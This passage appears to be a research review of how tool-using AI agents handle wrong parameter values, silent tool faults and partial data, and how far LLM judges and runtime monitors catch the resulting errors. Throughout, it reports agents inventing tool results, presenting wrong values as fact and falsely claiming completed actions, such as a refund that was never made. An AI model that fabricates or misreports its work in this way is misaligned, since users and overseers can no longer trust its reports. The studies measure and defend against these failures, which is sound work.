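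*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a typical schema check. Before each call, a small program checks that every required field is present, that each value has the right type, and that any value restricted to a list is on that list. Some tools add their own checks. For example, the error logs in *MCPToolBench++* (2025) show map tools rejecting coordinates that were out of range. A range check catches a latitude of 200 degrees but misses the latitude of the wrong city, because that value is still in range.

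When a call fails a check in ToolScan, the agent can try again after receiving feedback on the format, the tool name, and which parameters exist and what types they need. Models solved more tasks with this feedback, and without it they often repeated the same mistake. The feedback does not cover whether a parameter's value is correct.

A warning also has to be something the agent can act on. In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) collected 3,001 error messages from 150 widely used MCP servers and found that 949 of them include instructions for what to do next. Many were written for human programmers, with instructions such as editing a configuration file or opening a web page, which an agent that can only call tools cannot do. The five OpenAI models they tested followed the advice anyway. With GitHub's message "Wait before retrying",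 the models recovered from a rate limit only 6% of the time, compared with 88% when the message named the call to repeat. Agents do respond to error messages, sometimes too literally, but a wrong value that fits the schema produces no message for them to respond to.

### Where wrong values come from

Some wrong values start with the user. For *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 real web services, then sorted the faulty ones. Of these, 56.0% lacked a necessary detail, such as the time in a request to set an alarm. Another 17.3% contained a mistake, such as a mistyped password, and 15.3% asked for something the tools could not do. The remaining 11.3% were ambiguous.

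Wang and colleagues used this to build a benchmark, NoisyToolBench. They spoiled 200 clear requests in the same four ways and wrote down the question a careful assistant would ask about each. When a model doesn't ask, it often invents the missing value. They then added a prompt telling the model to check for gaps and ask about them before calling any tool. The table shows results without and with that prompt for requests that lack a detail.

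| Model | Asked the right question | Made the right calls | Gave the right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52% → 90% | 48% → 58% | 34% → 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% → 54% | 26% → 50% | 20% → 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% → 80% | 22% → 52% | 16% → 34% |
| o3-mini | 0% → 78% | 16% → 54% | 16% → 52% |

The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, almost never asked unless the prompt told them to. They still made some correct calls. Wang and colleagues credit the models' reasoning, though a lucky guess at an obvious value would score the same. GPT-4o asked far more often with the prompt, but its final answers hardly improved, so knowing the right value was not always enough. They attribute the invented values to training models to predict the next token. That may be right, but their experiments don't test it, and the habit doesn't seem deeply ingrained, since a few lines of prompt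 can largely remove it.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, contrasts ToolScan, which describes what went wrong in the call, with NoisyToolBench, which describes what was missing from the request. Both of these older benchmarks used short tasks and models that are now old. Two newer benchmarks study the problem in longer tasks. *LHAW* (2026) gives models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 incomplete instructions and a tool for asking the user questions. *AM-Bench* (2026) runs 48 tasks, each in a complete version and in six versions with missing or ambiguous goals, context or constraints.

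An agent can also pick the wrong record even when the request is clear to the person who wrote it. If the hotel search returns five hotels and the agent copies the identifier from the wrong line, the price tool accepts it because it is a real identifier. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tests requests such as "email Alex about the launch" in a company with more than one Alex. Across 60 tasks, five models and six ways of running them, the agents never used the wrong tool, but under the methods that acted immediately, they chose the wrong person, document or account in 24% to 26% of runs.

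The researchers designed the tasks to be confusing, so the one-quarter figure is not an estimate of the everyday rate. Their remedy is a check that blocks each call until every name in the request has been matched to a single record. In their test, this eliminated all wrong-record actions, but the agents completed fewer tasks directly because they stopped to ask questions.

A third cause is a harness that does not show models the parameter schemas. Gurram (2026), in *Auditing Automated Evaluation, Error Propagation, and Runtime Mitigation in Tool-Using Language Agents*, used such a harness. The models had to guess what each tool accepted, and GPT-4o mini in particular sent many calls that failed validation. When Gurram reran GPT-4o mini with the schemas in the prompt, its accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. Malformed calls largely disappeared, so most of the gain probably came from fixing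 calls that the tools had been rejecting.

### One wrong value, inserted on purpose

The rest of Gurram's study measures how much damage a wrong value does once the tool has accepted it. The tasks cover subjects such as calendars, weather and invented patient records, with as few as three tools in a domain. Each tool is simulated by a small program that always returns the same result for the same values, so Gurram can work out what the correct calls would have returned and compare the agent's answer with that. This is rarely possible with live services.

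A program called the validator does the comparison, without using a language model. It checks whether the agent called the right tools, passed the right parameters, left the right end state, and gave values in its answer that agree with what the correct calls return. Gurram used it to re-score 33,583 stored traces from 13 agents, but the experiment with wrong values covers only the seven agents with suitable traces.

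Each pair in the experiment is two runs of the same task by the same model. In only one of them, software catches the first tool call and swaps one important value for a different valid one before the tool runs. For example, an agent that asks for the weather in London gets the weather in Manchester, with no error message. Over 1,085 pairs, the error rate rises from 52.4% without the swap to 74.5% with it, an increase of 22.0 points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5).

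In the paired runs, the agents solved 516 tasks without the swap and got 286 of those (55.4%) wrong with it. Another 47 tasks were wrong without the swap and right with it. A wrong value has no obvious way of helping, so those 47 mostly reflect chance differences between two runs of the same task. The net change is (286 − 47) / 1,085, or the 22.0 points.

Part of this rise follows from the scoring rule. The validator requires correct parameters, so once the swapped call has run, the agent can pass only by noticing the problem and repeating the call. In 157 of the 286 tasks that went wrong, it never did. In 135 of these, the answer also contained values that the correct calls don't support, such as Manchester's temperature given as London's. In the other 22, the validator rejected the call but not the values in the answer, as in the hotel booking when May and June cost the same. Without those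 22 tasks, the overall increase would still be about 20 points.

The remaining 129 tasks failed in other ways. The agent never finished the job in 48, refused to answer in 39, and fabricated a result in 27. Users can see a refusal, but they usually can't spot the wrong temperature, because when the altered call ran without an error, the swapped-in value, such as the name "Manchester", appeared in only 22.1% of the answers.

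The effect varies a great deal between models.

| Model | Pairs | Errors without the wrong value | Errors with it | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 175 | 53.1% | 89.1% | 36.0 |
| o3-mini | 35 | 22.9% | 57.1% | 34.3 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 175 | 42.3% | 75.4% | 33.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 175 | 29.7% | 62.3% | 32.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 175 | 33.7% | 58.3% | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 175 | 66.9% | 69.7% | 2.9 |
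| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 175 | 94.9% | 95.4% | 0.6 |

The last two models look almost unaffected only because they executed so few calls, and a wrong value can't do harm in a call that isn't executed. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed no calls in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o mini executed none in 95.

Gurram also looks separately at the 376 pairs in which the altered run executed at least one call and none failed validation. In these pairs, the error rate rises 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%, and two thirds of the tasks that the agent solved without the swap fail with it (186 of 277). This comes closer to the effect of interest, but the comparison is descriptive rather than causal because Gurram selected the pairs by what happened after the swap. For example, if an agent noticed something odd and its second attempt then failed validation, the pair was excluded. The selection also favours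 models that handle the tools well, so the results may not carry over to other models.

### How far the result carries

The 22 points come from one harness, a few simulated tools and models no newer than 2025. Gurram altered only one value, always in the first call, and ran each version of a task once. Agents failed more than half the tasks before Gurram altered anything, and a task that already fails cannot get worse on this measure, so the average probably understates the damage to a competent agent. But a current model might be much better at noticing that a result doesn't match its request.

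The experiment also differs from ordinary use in that the agents had mostly written the correct value, and the software then changed it without their knowledge. An agent that misread June as May itself would have less reason to find the result odd. The experiment therefore measures what happens after a wrong value gets through, but does not measure how often agents produce one.

*When Tool Outputs Go Wrong* reports a much smaller effect. It takes successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from several articles, replaces one important tool result with a corrupted one, and lets the run continue with uncorrupted tools. Over 3,175 altered runs on three models, 87.5% of the runs that could be judged still reached the correct answer. The paper corrupts the tool's output rather than the agent's call, but the two are similar from the agent's side. The most likely reason for the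 difference is that a model can search again for a fact about a famous person, or remember it, but has no second source for an invented patient's test results. A wrong value is presumably most dangerous when the tool is the only source of the information, as with most company databases.

### Why the LLM judges barely noticed

Gurram scored the same 1,085 pairs in three other ways. The first was a majority vote by three LLM judges (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash) on whether the answer matched a reference text. The second used GPT-4o mini as the only judge. The third was simple text matching, which accepts an answer if it contains the beginning of the reference or any of its words longer than three letters.

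| Evaluator | Errors without the wrong value | Change, all pairs | Change, altered run executed cleanly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 52.4% | +22.0 points | +44.7 points |
| Three LLM judges | 67.2% | +2.5 points | +9.6 points |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 51.4% | +4.6 points | +13.6 points |
| Text matching | 35.0% | −3.2 points | −9.6 points |

The confidence interval for the three judges runs from −0.2 to 5.6 points, so a researcher with only their verdicts could not have ruled out that the wrong value made no difference.

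The main problem is that the reference texts describe the task without giving its answer, with something like "reports the current weather in London". A judge given that sentence and the answer "London is sunny, 18 degrees" can tell that the answer is on topic, but not whether the 18 degrees came from London or Manchester. The ensemble was also strict. It marked about two thirds of the answers wrong even without the swap, so there were few answers marked correct that the swap could change to wrong.

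Text matching does even worse, because its scores improve after the swap. Gurram points out that an answer about the wrong city still contains words from the reference. This explains why text matching doesn't detect the damage, but not really why the scores improve.

The choice of evaluator also changes which models look good. The next table covers ordinary runs, with no value swapped, and only tasks that the validator can check.

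| Model | Validator | Text matching | Three LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 77.1% | 54.3% | 48.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.3% | 71.2% | 34.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 66.3% | 74.2% | 43.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56.5% | 60.8% | 20.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 47.1% | 68.3% | 30.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 32.7% | 52.6% | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.6% | 63.4% | 29.4% |

Seven models make 21 pairs. Text matching puts 12 of those pairs in the same order as the validator and 9 in the opposite order, which is not much better than chance. The ensemble matches the validator's order on 16. The extreme case is Gemini 2.0 Flash, which executed no tool in 94% of these runs, but its answers mention the right city or meeting, which is all that text matching checks.

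Three annotators labelled 100 traces as correct or incorrect, using the same descriptive references as the LLM judges. Gurram measures each evaluator's agreement with the annotators' majority label using Cohen's kappa, κ = (p − c) / (1 − c), where p is the share of traces on which the two agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. A κ of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Text matching scored −0.01, and the LLM judges scored between 0.27 and 0.54. When the judges' instructions were reworded, their κ ranged from 0.21 to 0.72. Since the annotators couldn't see the correct values either, a high κ would show only that a judge reads a description the way people do.

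The validator may suit these traces better than new ones, because Gurram wrote parts of it while looking at the data it scores. The specifications of the correct calls that came with the tasks were also poor, and contradicted the request in 38% of the tasks that the validator can check. Errors in a reference make trace-based scores that rely on it less reliable, so somebody has to check the reference.

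### Answers written before the tool had run

Gemini 2.0 Flash executed so few tools partly because of a flaw in the harness. The models in this study wrote their tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness then searched for a call or a final answer. Nothing made the model stop after writing a call, so it could go on to make up a result and write a final answer in the same text. The harness gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without executing the call.

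Among the runs with a swapped value, Gurram found 469 traces from the commercial models in which no tool call was executed, and 462 of them had this pattern. Not all of them count as fabrication, because an answer may state that it has no data. A rule therefore flags a trace only if no tool returned anything and the answer still reports a tool result. An LLM judge provides the second estimate. The table shows six of the 13 models.

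| Model | Runs with a tool call | Fabrication, by the rule | Fabrication, by an LLM judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 42.5% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5% | 38.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 61% | 17.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 40% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rule gives rates from 0% to 42.5% across the 13 models. It rarely flags a trace wrongly but misses about a third of the traces the judge flags, so its rates are lower bounds. The judge's figures are provisional because no person has labelled these traces yet.

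The 42.5% fabrication rate depends partly on the harness, so it is not a general measure of how often models make up tool results. Qwen2.5 14B issued tool calls in 61% of its runs here and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls. A harness that stops the model after each call, or rejects a final answer that follows an unexecuted call, would prevent much of the fabrication. But GPT-4o never fabricated a result in the same harness, so the model matters as well.

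The simulated tools might also have contributed to the fabrication. In a pilot, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with real ones, such as web search and a Python interpreter. They fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4.1, however, fabricated noticeably less with real tools. The pilot used different tasks from the main study and can't confirm the effect of a wrong value.

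### A monitor that mostly stays silent at random

Gurram also tested a monitor that watches each run and withholds the answer after a second error from a tool or schema validation, or if the answer contains a number that no tool returned. It seemed to work well for GPT-4o mini. Under text matching, the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%.

However, the monitor withheld a third of all answers, which always reduces the number of wrong ones. Withholding the same number at random would have cut the share of wrong answers from 55.8% to 55.8% × (1 − 0.335) = 37.1%. Only about 4 points of the 23-point drop therefore come from the monitor's choice of which answers to withhold. On three open-weight models, the monitor chose no better than chance.

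The result for GPT-4o mini looks worse when the validator is used. On the tasks the validator can check, the monitor withheld 186 answers. The same model without the monitor had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly, but withholding 186 answers at random would have caught about 130 wrong ones. Some of this difference is noise between runs, but there is no sign that the monitor picks out wrong answers better than chance. One cause is that its test for unsupported numbers also flags list numbering and parts of dates.

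The monitor also cannot detect the error this study is about. Its error counter triggered in 3.2% of runs with a swapped value and in 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one. A wrong but valid value produces no error to count, and the numbers in the answer do come from a tool. To catch the error, a monitor would have to compare the call with the user's request, which was about London. Gurram tried such a check, and it separated the altered runs from the others, but partly because the experiment creates the mismatch that the check looks for.

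### What Gurram withdrew

Several claims in the first version of the paper no longer stand, so it matters which version is cited. That version reported that a wrong parameter leads to a wrong answer with a probability of about 0.62. Gurram had calculated this figure by dividing each run into stages and measuring how often an error passed from one stage to the next. On rereading the scoring code, Gurram found that a run entered the second stage if one of its calls had failed with an error or if text matching had already marked its answer wrong. In most runs of the first kind, the swapped value had never reached a tool, and runs of the second kind had failed by definition because their answers were already marked wrong. The paired experiment replaced this calculation.

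The first version also treated a model's abilities to reject wrong values and to recover from them as separate. Its measure of rejection mostly captured whether the model called a tool at all, so Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to reject 95% of wrong values because it made almost no calls. Gurram withdrew that finding too, along with the claim that the monitor reduces fabricated results in every model that calls tools.

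## Why does a broken trace end in a plausible answer?

An agent's model writes the final answer from whatever the run has put into its input. The basic loop doesn't check this answer against the tool results, so an answer based on a partial result, or on none, can read just like a sound one.

This could happen to the hotel agent in several ways. The price tool might return the price for only the first of the two nights, and the agent might report that as the price of the stay. The agent might get the correct price of 310 dollars but report one from the model's memory, a failure Soni labels result-ignore. The calendar tool might fail, and the agent might still tell the user it has saved the stay. Or the price might come back blank, and the agent might make up 290 dollars. In Gurram's experiment, some models reported results when no tool had run.

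### Breaking tools on purpose

To study these failures, *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) introduces RetryRealistic, a test environment that makes a chosen tool call fail. Four of its eight tools read, write, list and check files, and the other four run shell commands, query databases, send web requests and do arithmetic. The files and databases are real, but a local server with fixed responses stands in for the web. The 30 tasks have known correct answers, and the minimum number of tool calls per task ranges from two to seven. In every task, an agent that notices the failure can reach the answer by another route.

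Each fault affects the first call that matches the task's target. Timeouts, network errors and locked databases are temporary, so each retry has a 50% chance of working. The other six faults persist, so the agent must find another way to get the data or report that it couldn't. Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents three times on every suitable pair of task and fault, which gave 2,100 faulted runs.

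An LLM judge, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the correct one. The paper labels an answer "fabricated" if it states a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The value need not be made up, since a wrong answer can come from a real but incomplete tool result. The paper's "honest failure" label includes runs that produced no answer. The last column shows how many of the unsuccessful runs ended in a wrong answer stated as fact.

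| Model | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | No result given | Wrong answers as a share of unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% | 32% |
| All four | 45.6% | 17.3% | 37.1% | 32% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovers almost as often as DeepSeek-V4, but about half of Haiku's failures look like successes. The paper does not report scores for runs without a fault, so some failures may have other causes, especially for the weakest model.

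The next table sorts the same runs by fault.

| Fault | Wrong answer stated as fact | Correct | No result given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 39.5% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 55.6% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 6.6% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 60.0% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 58.3% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 33.3% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 55.6% | 33.3% |
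| Not found | 11.1% | 58.6% | 30.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 55.3% | 38.6% |

Denied permission usually stops the agent from solving the task but seldom leads to a confident wrong answer. Partial data leads to one in more than a third of runs. Its true effect may be larger, because only 223 of the 324 runs meant to have this fault had altered data. The fault didn't fire in 17 runs and changed nothing in another 84. If all of the wrong answers came from the 223 runs with altered data, the rate among those runs would be about 56%.

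Kaynar and colleagues' results suggest that partial data is unusually dangerous. The results give weaker support to the paper's own conclusion, that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explains 6.1% of the variance in these wrong answers and the model explains 3.8%, so both leave most of it unexplained. The eight faults other than partial data also differ less from one another (6.1% to 16.4%) than the four models do (5.5% to 25.9%).

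### Half the rows and a total of $32,000

In one run, the agent had to report total revenue, but the tool returned only half of the rows, without an error message. The agent added those rows up correctly and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750.

The agent's only mistake was to treat half the rows as all of them. The call was valid, the result had the expected form, and the agent correctly added the rows it had. A reader of the trace couldn't find the error without knowing how many rows the source contained.

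Kaynar and colleagues call this "silent ingestion": the agent accepts faulty data when it first receives them and builds its answer on them. The alternative explanation is that agents retry a broken call, become confused and make something up. To compare the two, the researchers counted how often agents retried a visibly failing call when the fault was persistent. Runs with at most one retry ended in a confident wrong answer 20.7% of the time, compared with 7.0% for runs with three or more.

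That comparison is weaker than it looks. Partial data do not cause a visible failure, so most runs with partial data fall into the low-retry group regardless of how the agent assesses the data, and they raise that group's error rate. When only denied permissions and required logins are counted, the error rate was between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

The runs with partial or malformed data provide better evidence. In 554 of these 609 runs, agents repeated the affected call at most once, and 27.8% of those 554 runs ended in a confident wrong answer. Agents can therefore go wrong without retrying a broken tool many times, although an agent could doubt a result without repeating the call.

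The researchers then varied only the content of the tool's response, keeping the task, the tool and the point of failure the same.

| What the call returned | Correct | Wrong answer stated as fact | No result given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 42.0% | 35.2% | 22.8% |
| A valid but empty result | 55.6% | 19.8% | 24.7% |
| A message that the data were unavailable | 60.5% | 16.0% | 23.5% |

Replacing the partial data with a plain refusal cut confident wrong answers by more than half, and agents also found the correct answer more often. The rate of confident wrong answers fell from 25% to zero for DeepSeek-V4, but only from 37% to 33% for Llama 3.1 8B. This weakest model often answered wrongly even when the tool returned a message that there were no data.

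### Does written reasoning help?

Kaynar and colleagues also ran the agents without letting them write out their reasoning before each action. The share of correct answers barely changed (45.6% against 45.5%), but confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. Writing out their reasoning therefore helped the agents avoid false claims without helping them solve more tasks.

The paper's explanation is that reasoning gives the agent a chance to notice incomplete data. That fits the results for partial data, where the rate rose from 38% to 52%. But the rate rose for every fault, including those with a clear error message, so reasoning probably also helps the agent decide how to handle a problem it can already see.

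Other studies disagree about the effect. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials and found that reasoning versions of models noticed fewer failures than their ordinary versions. The reasoning versions changed their plans more often but recovered no better. The study compared separately trained versions of a model, rather than one agent with written reasoning switched on and off.

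In the same study, agents reacted as if something had gone wrong in 91.3% of trials after an error message, but in only 58.8% after a wrong value in the normal format. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials that had none, so some of the apparent detection of silent faults (those without an error message) was probably general suspicion that happened to be right.

### What the monitor catches

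Kaynar and colleagues built a monitor to catch wrong answers before they reach the user. It combines a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, with checks written in ordinary code. Once an error has appeared in the trace, Sonnet reviews each step and can send the agent advice.

When the agent submits an answer, the code searches the tool outputs for the answer's main values and rejects the answer if none of them appears. If the answer has no value to check, the code prompts the agent to restate its result. For sums, averages and counts, the code also recalculates the result from the rows the agent retrieved. Sonnet then checks only whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it was given. After a rejection, the agent may revise its answer once.

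The researchers first asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 39 were of correct answers and 46 were of wrong ones, so the model was little better than chance at choosing which answers to reject.

| Outcome | No monitor | Full monitor | Without Sonnet's final check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 56.3% | 54.7% |
| Wrong answer stated as fact | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
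| No result given | 37.1% | 33.0% | 31.9% |
| Wrong answer stated as fact, partial data only | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The code was therefore not the only cause of the drop to 10.8%. The paper calls the version in the last column "code-only" but describes it only as having Sonnet's final check switched off. It's unclear whether Sonnet still gave advice during those runs.

The monitor does little about the $32,000 error. It starts reviewing steps only after an error message, and in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data it never intervened. The checks on the final answer also miss the error, because recalculating from the same half of the rows gives $32,000 again. Like Gurram's monitor, these checks pass a wrong value if a tool returned it, such as the hotel agent's 216 euros. They can detect an invented value or a wrong sum, but not a correct calculation from incomplete data. The first check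 rejects only answers with no supported value, so an answer with one real value and one invented one can pass it.

A simple instruction not to invent data has the same weakness. It lowered confident wrong answers from 15% to 6% after a denied permission, but did not help with partial data (38% against 40%). An agent that assumes the data is complete has no reason to think the instruction applies.

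### A success message with nothing behind it

Sometimes a tool reports success but returns no usable value. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested this with 1,024 requests for a single exact value, such as the balance of an invented bank account. The tool never supplied the value, so the only right response was to say so. If the tool returned "#Zx!!" with the status "ok", an agent might answer that the balance is $4,182.30, or wrongly claim that it isn't allowed to look up balances. Sethi and colleagues count both responses as misleading.

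With a typical instruction to base the answer on the tool's result, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a misleading response to 14.1% of the 688 requests in the main analysis. If the tool reported an error or a timeout, it never did so. If the tool reported success, the rate depended on what stood in place of the value:

| What the tool returned with the status "ok" | Misleading responses |
|---|---|
| A placeholder marking the value as redacted | 45.3% |
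| Unreadable characters | 23.3% |
| Outdated data | 18.6% |
| A response without the needed field | 14.0% |
| An empty result | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | 3.5% |

The rates for placeholders and unreadable characters include answers that repeat the useless text as if it were the value. Most users would notice that a balance of "#Zx!!" is wrong, so believable invented values are probably rarer than the table suggests.

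The 3.5% for cut-off responses is far below the 38.3% for partial data in RetryRealistic, but the two tests cut off different things. Here the agent needed one value and could see that it was missing. In RetryRealistic it often received a shortened list, which looks like a complete list with fewer rows.

Sethi and colleagues also reduced misleading responses from 14.1% to 0.9% by telling the model to write a line before its answer saying whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. They think this works because the line gives the model an accepted alternative to answering. Agent frameworks supply ready-made instructions for agents, but none of the nine they examined covered what to do when a tool fails. However, every request in the test of the added line had an unusable result, so a model that always wrote FAILED would have scored perfectly. The experiment therefore can't show how often the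 instruction makes an agent reject good data. The instruction would also be unlikely to help with the $32,000 total, because that agent would probably have written OK.

### Adopting a wrong result after noticing the conflict

Agents may go wrong because they don't notice a fault, as silent ingestion suggests, but Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) show that they often go wrong even when they do notice it (*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, first released as *Agents Trust Tools Too Much*).

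Fourteen models received altered results from three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarises documents, and a program that runs code. In one example, search results about the German chancellor named the former chancellor Olaf Scholz. The adoption rate is how often altered content that appeared in a tool result reached the final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate for questions the model could usually answer correctly without the tool.

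| Tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second language model | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code execution | 35.5% | 33.5% |

Believing a search result over memory is often sensible because a model's memory goes out of date. That reason doesn't apply to facts that never change, yet the override rate for those was also above 50%. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several switched to Albert II after reading the altered results. The reason doesn't apply to arithmetic either. The four GPT models solved 85% to 94% of the calculations without a tool, but adopted the wrong result on 49% to 60% of those they could solve.

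Larger models have this problem too. On a subset of the search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 adopted the altered answer about half the time and had override rates between 33% and 40%.

Yang and colleagues also read the reasoning that two Qwen models wrote before adopting a wrong result from the code tool. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% to 96% of these runs and contained the correct value in 64% to 73%, but the models still gave the user the wrong number. Two GPT models mentioned a conflict in only 4% to 14% of such runs, but their provider releases only summaries of their reasoning, so the true figure could be higher. Across the search and code tests, the final answer warned the user in only 4.2% of the runs that adopted a wrong result. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned users unusually often, the figure is 1.5%.

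In a comparison of six models, the models adopted wrong calculations 40.2% of the time when a tool returned them and 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same output. The conditions also differed in other ways, such as whether the model had access to tools, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of trust in tools. Telling the models to check conflicting results with further calls reduced adoption from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, but only from 75.4% to 70.0% for search.

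Stronger models may not be better at rejecting wrong tool results. Yang and colleagues found that larger models generally adopted fewer of them, though not with every tool. *When the Tool Decides* (2026) found the opposite for agents that used a graph neural network, a model trained to classify items from their links to other items. The agents adopted the network's output wholesale, and those built on stronger models did so more completely.

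An agent also can't avoid the problem by always preferring its own knowledge. ToolFailBench penalises a model for keeping a remembered value over the tool's result, while Yang and colleagues treat that as the right response when they have altered the result. An agent that always trusts either its memory or the tool will fail one of the two tests, so it has to judge which source is more reliable in each case.

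### Wrong values in a long task

In a longer task, a wrong result can become the input to the next call. PlanBench-XL tests this with 1,665 simulated retail tools. Liu and colleagues began with 185 working tools. For each one, they wrote five unreliable versions, whose descriptions state the defect, and three replacements, which they use to block the working tool.

When the agent's search would return a blocked tool, the agent gets replacements instead. Some look the same as the original but return an error message. Others look the same but return a wrong value without an error, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund. A third kind does a related but different job and has an accurate description. All 327 tasks can still be solved by at least one route.

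GPT-5.4 solves 51.9% of the tasks without blocking, about 30% when only one route remains, and 11.4% when that route is the longest one. The other models in the blocking tests, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, also become less accurate, although Liu and colleagues show their results only in charts. When the researchers kept the same tools blocked and changed only the type of replacement, silent wrong values hurt all four models most. The 11.4% result reflects the length of the remaining route as well as silent faults.

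The traces show why silent faults do more damage. When a tool returned an error, the agents never passed the error message on as a value. After a silent fault, they passed the wrong value to a later tool in 42.2% of cases, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 75.5%. At most 3% of the replacements that any model called were of the third kind, so the models could usually tell from a tool's description that it did a different job.

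Many of the faulty values that tools returned without an error message were obviously wrong. In one run, GPT-5.4 looked for a payment account and got an error message. It then tried a similar tool, which returned "aaabbbundefined", and gave that to the user as the account reference. A truncated list that looked sensible would be much harder to catch.

Even without blocking, most failed runs of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash turned up some useful information before the agent made an unhelpful call and never recovered. Across the four models, 78% of the unhelpful calls in failed runs came after the agent had already found a tool that would have helped. The information gathered in such a run can still look like a plausible answer. For example, Llama 3.3 70B was asked for a payment's authorisation status, which was "approved", but it found and reported the order's status, "refunded".

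An agent can also reach the correct answer through an incorrect step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had to find the payment method used for a purchase, but it looked up the customer's default method. The two had the same identifier, so the answer matched the reference, and the run failed only because PlanBench-XL also checks the type of data.

Not every broken trace ends in a believable answer, and models differ sharply in how their failed runs end.

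| Model | Accuracy without blocking | Most common ending of a failed run | Share of failures, without blocking | Share of failures, with blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.1% | A wrong value given as the answer | 58.8% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 52.2% | More searching until the run ends | 90.8% | 85.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9% | A statement that it can't find the answer | 77.3% | 80.6% |
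| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0% | A wrong value given as the answer | 81.7% | 71.7% |

GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both fail a large share of the tasks. When GPT-5.4 fails, it usually reports the failure, although it stops working on tasks that it could still solve. DeepSeek-V4-Flash more often returns a wrong value that the user has to catch.

### Failures that nobody injected

Injected faults show what agents do after a tool fails, but they do not give failure rates in ordinary use. The 38.3% figure for partial data applies only to runs in which the researchers planned such a fault and placed it where it would affect the task.

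The overall rate of confident wrong answers caused by incomplete data depends on how often real tools return such data, which none of these fault-injection studies measures. If 0.5% of calls returned truncated data, independently of one another, a run of 25 calls would have a 1 − 0.995^25, or about 12%, chance of at least one such fault. If 38.3% of those runs ended in a confident wrong answer, that would be about 4.5% of all runs. If only 0.05% of calls returned truncated data, it would be about 0.5%. Both estimates are probably too high, because many truncated results would not affect the answer.

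Silent faults do occur in real tools. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) examines ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools. According to the paper, a tool may leave out the type of evidence, the organism or the scope of a search. The agent can then continue with a result that is narrower than it appears.

Agents have also falsely reported completed actions in runs without injected faults. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 9,876 runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests. In one case, an airline agent told the customer that it had changed the reservation and refunded $686, but the database contained no record of this.

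Advani calls such a case a false success. Among the 1,730 failed runs, false successes made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks. In the airline tasks, 393 of 1,797 runs failed, so false successes made up about 10% of all airline runs. Software identified them by phrases such as "successfully" in the agent's last message, and people who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5% of them.

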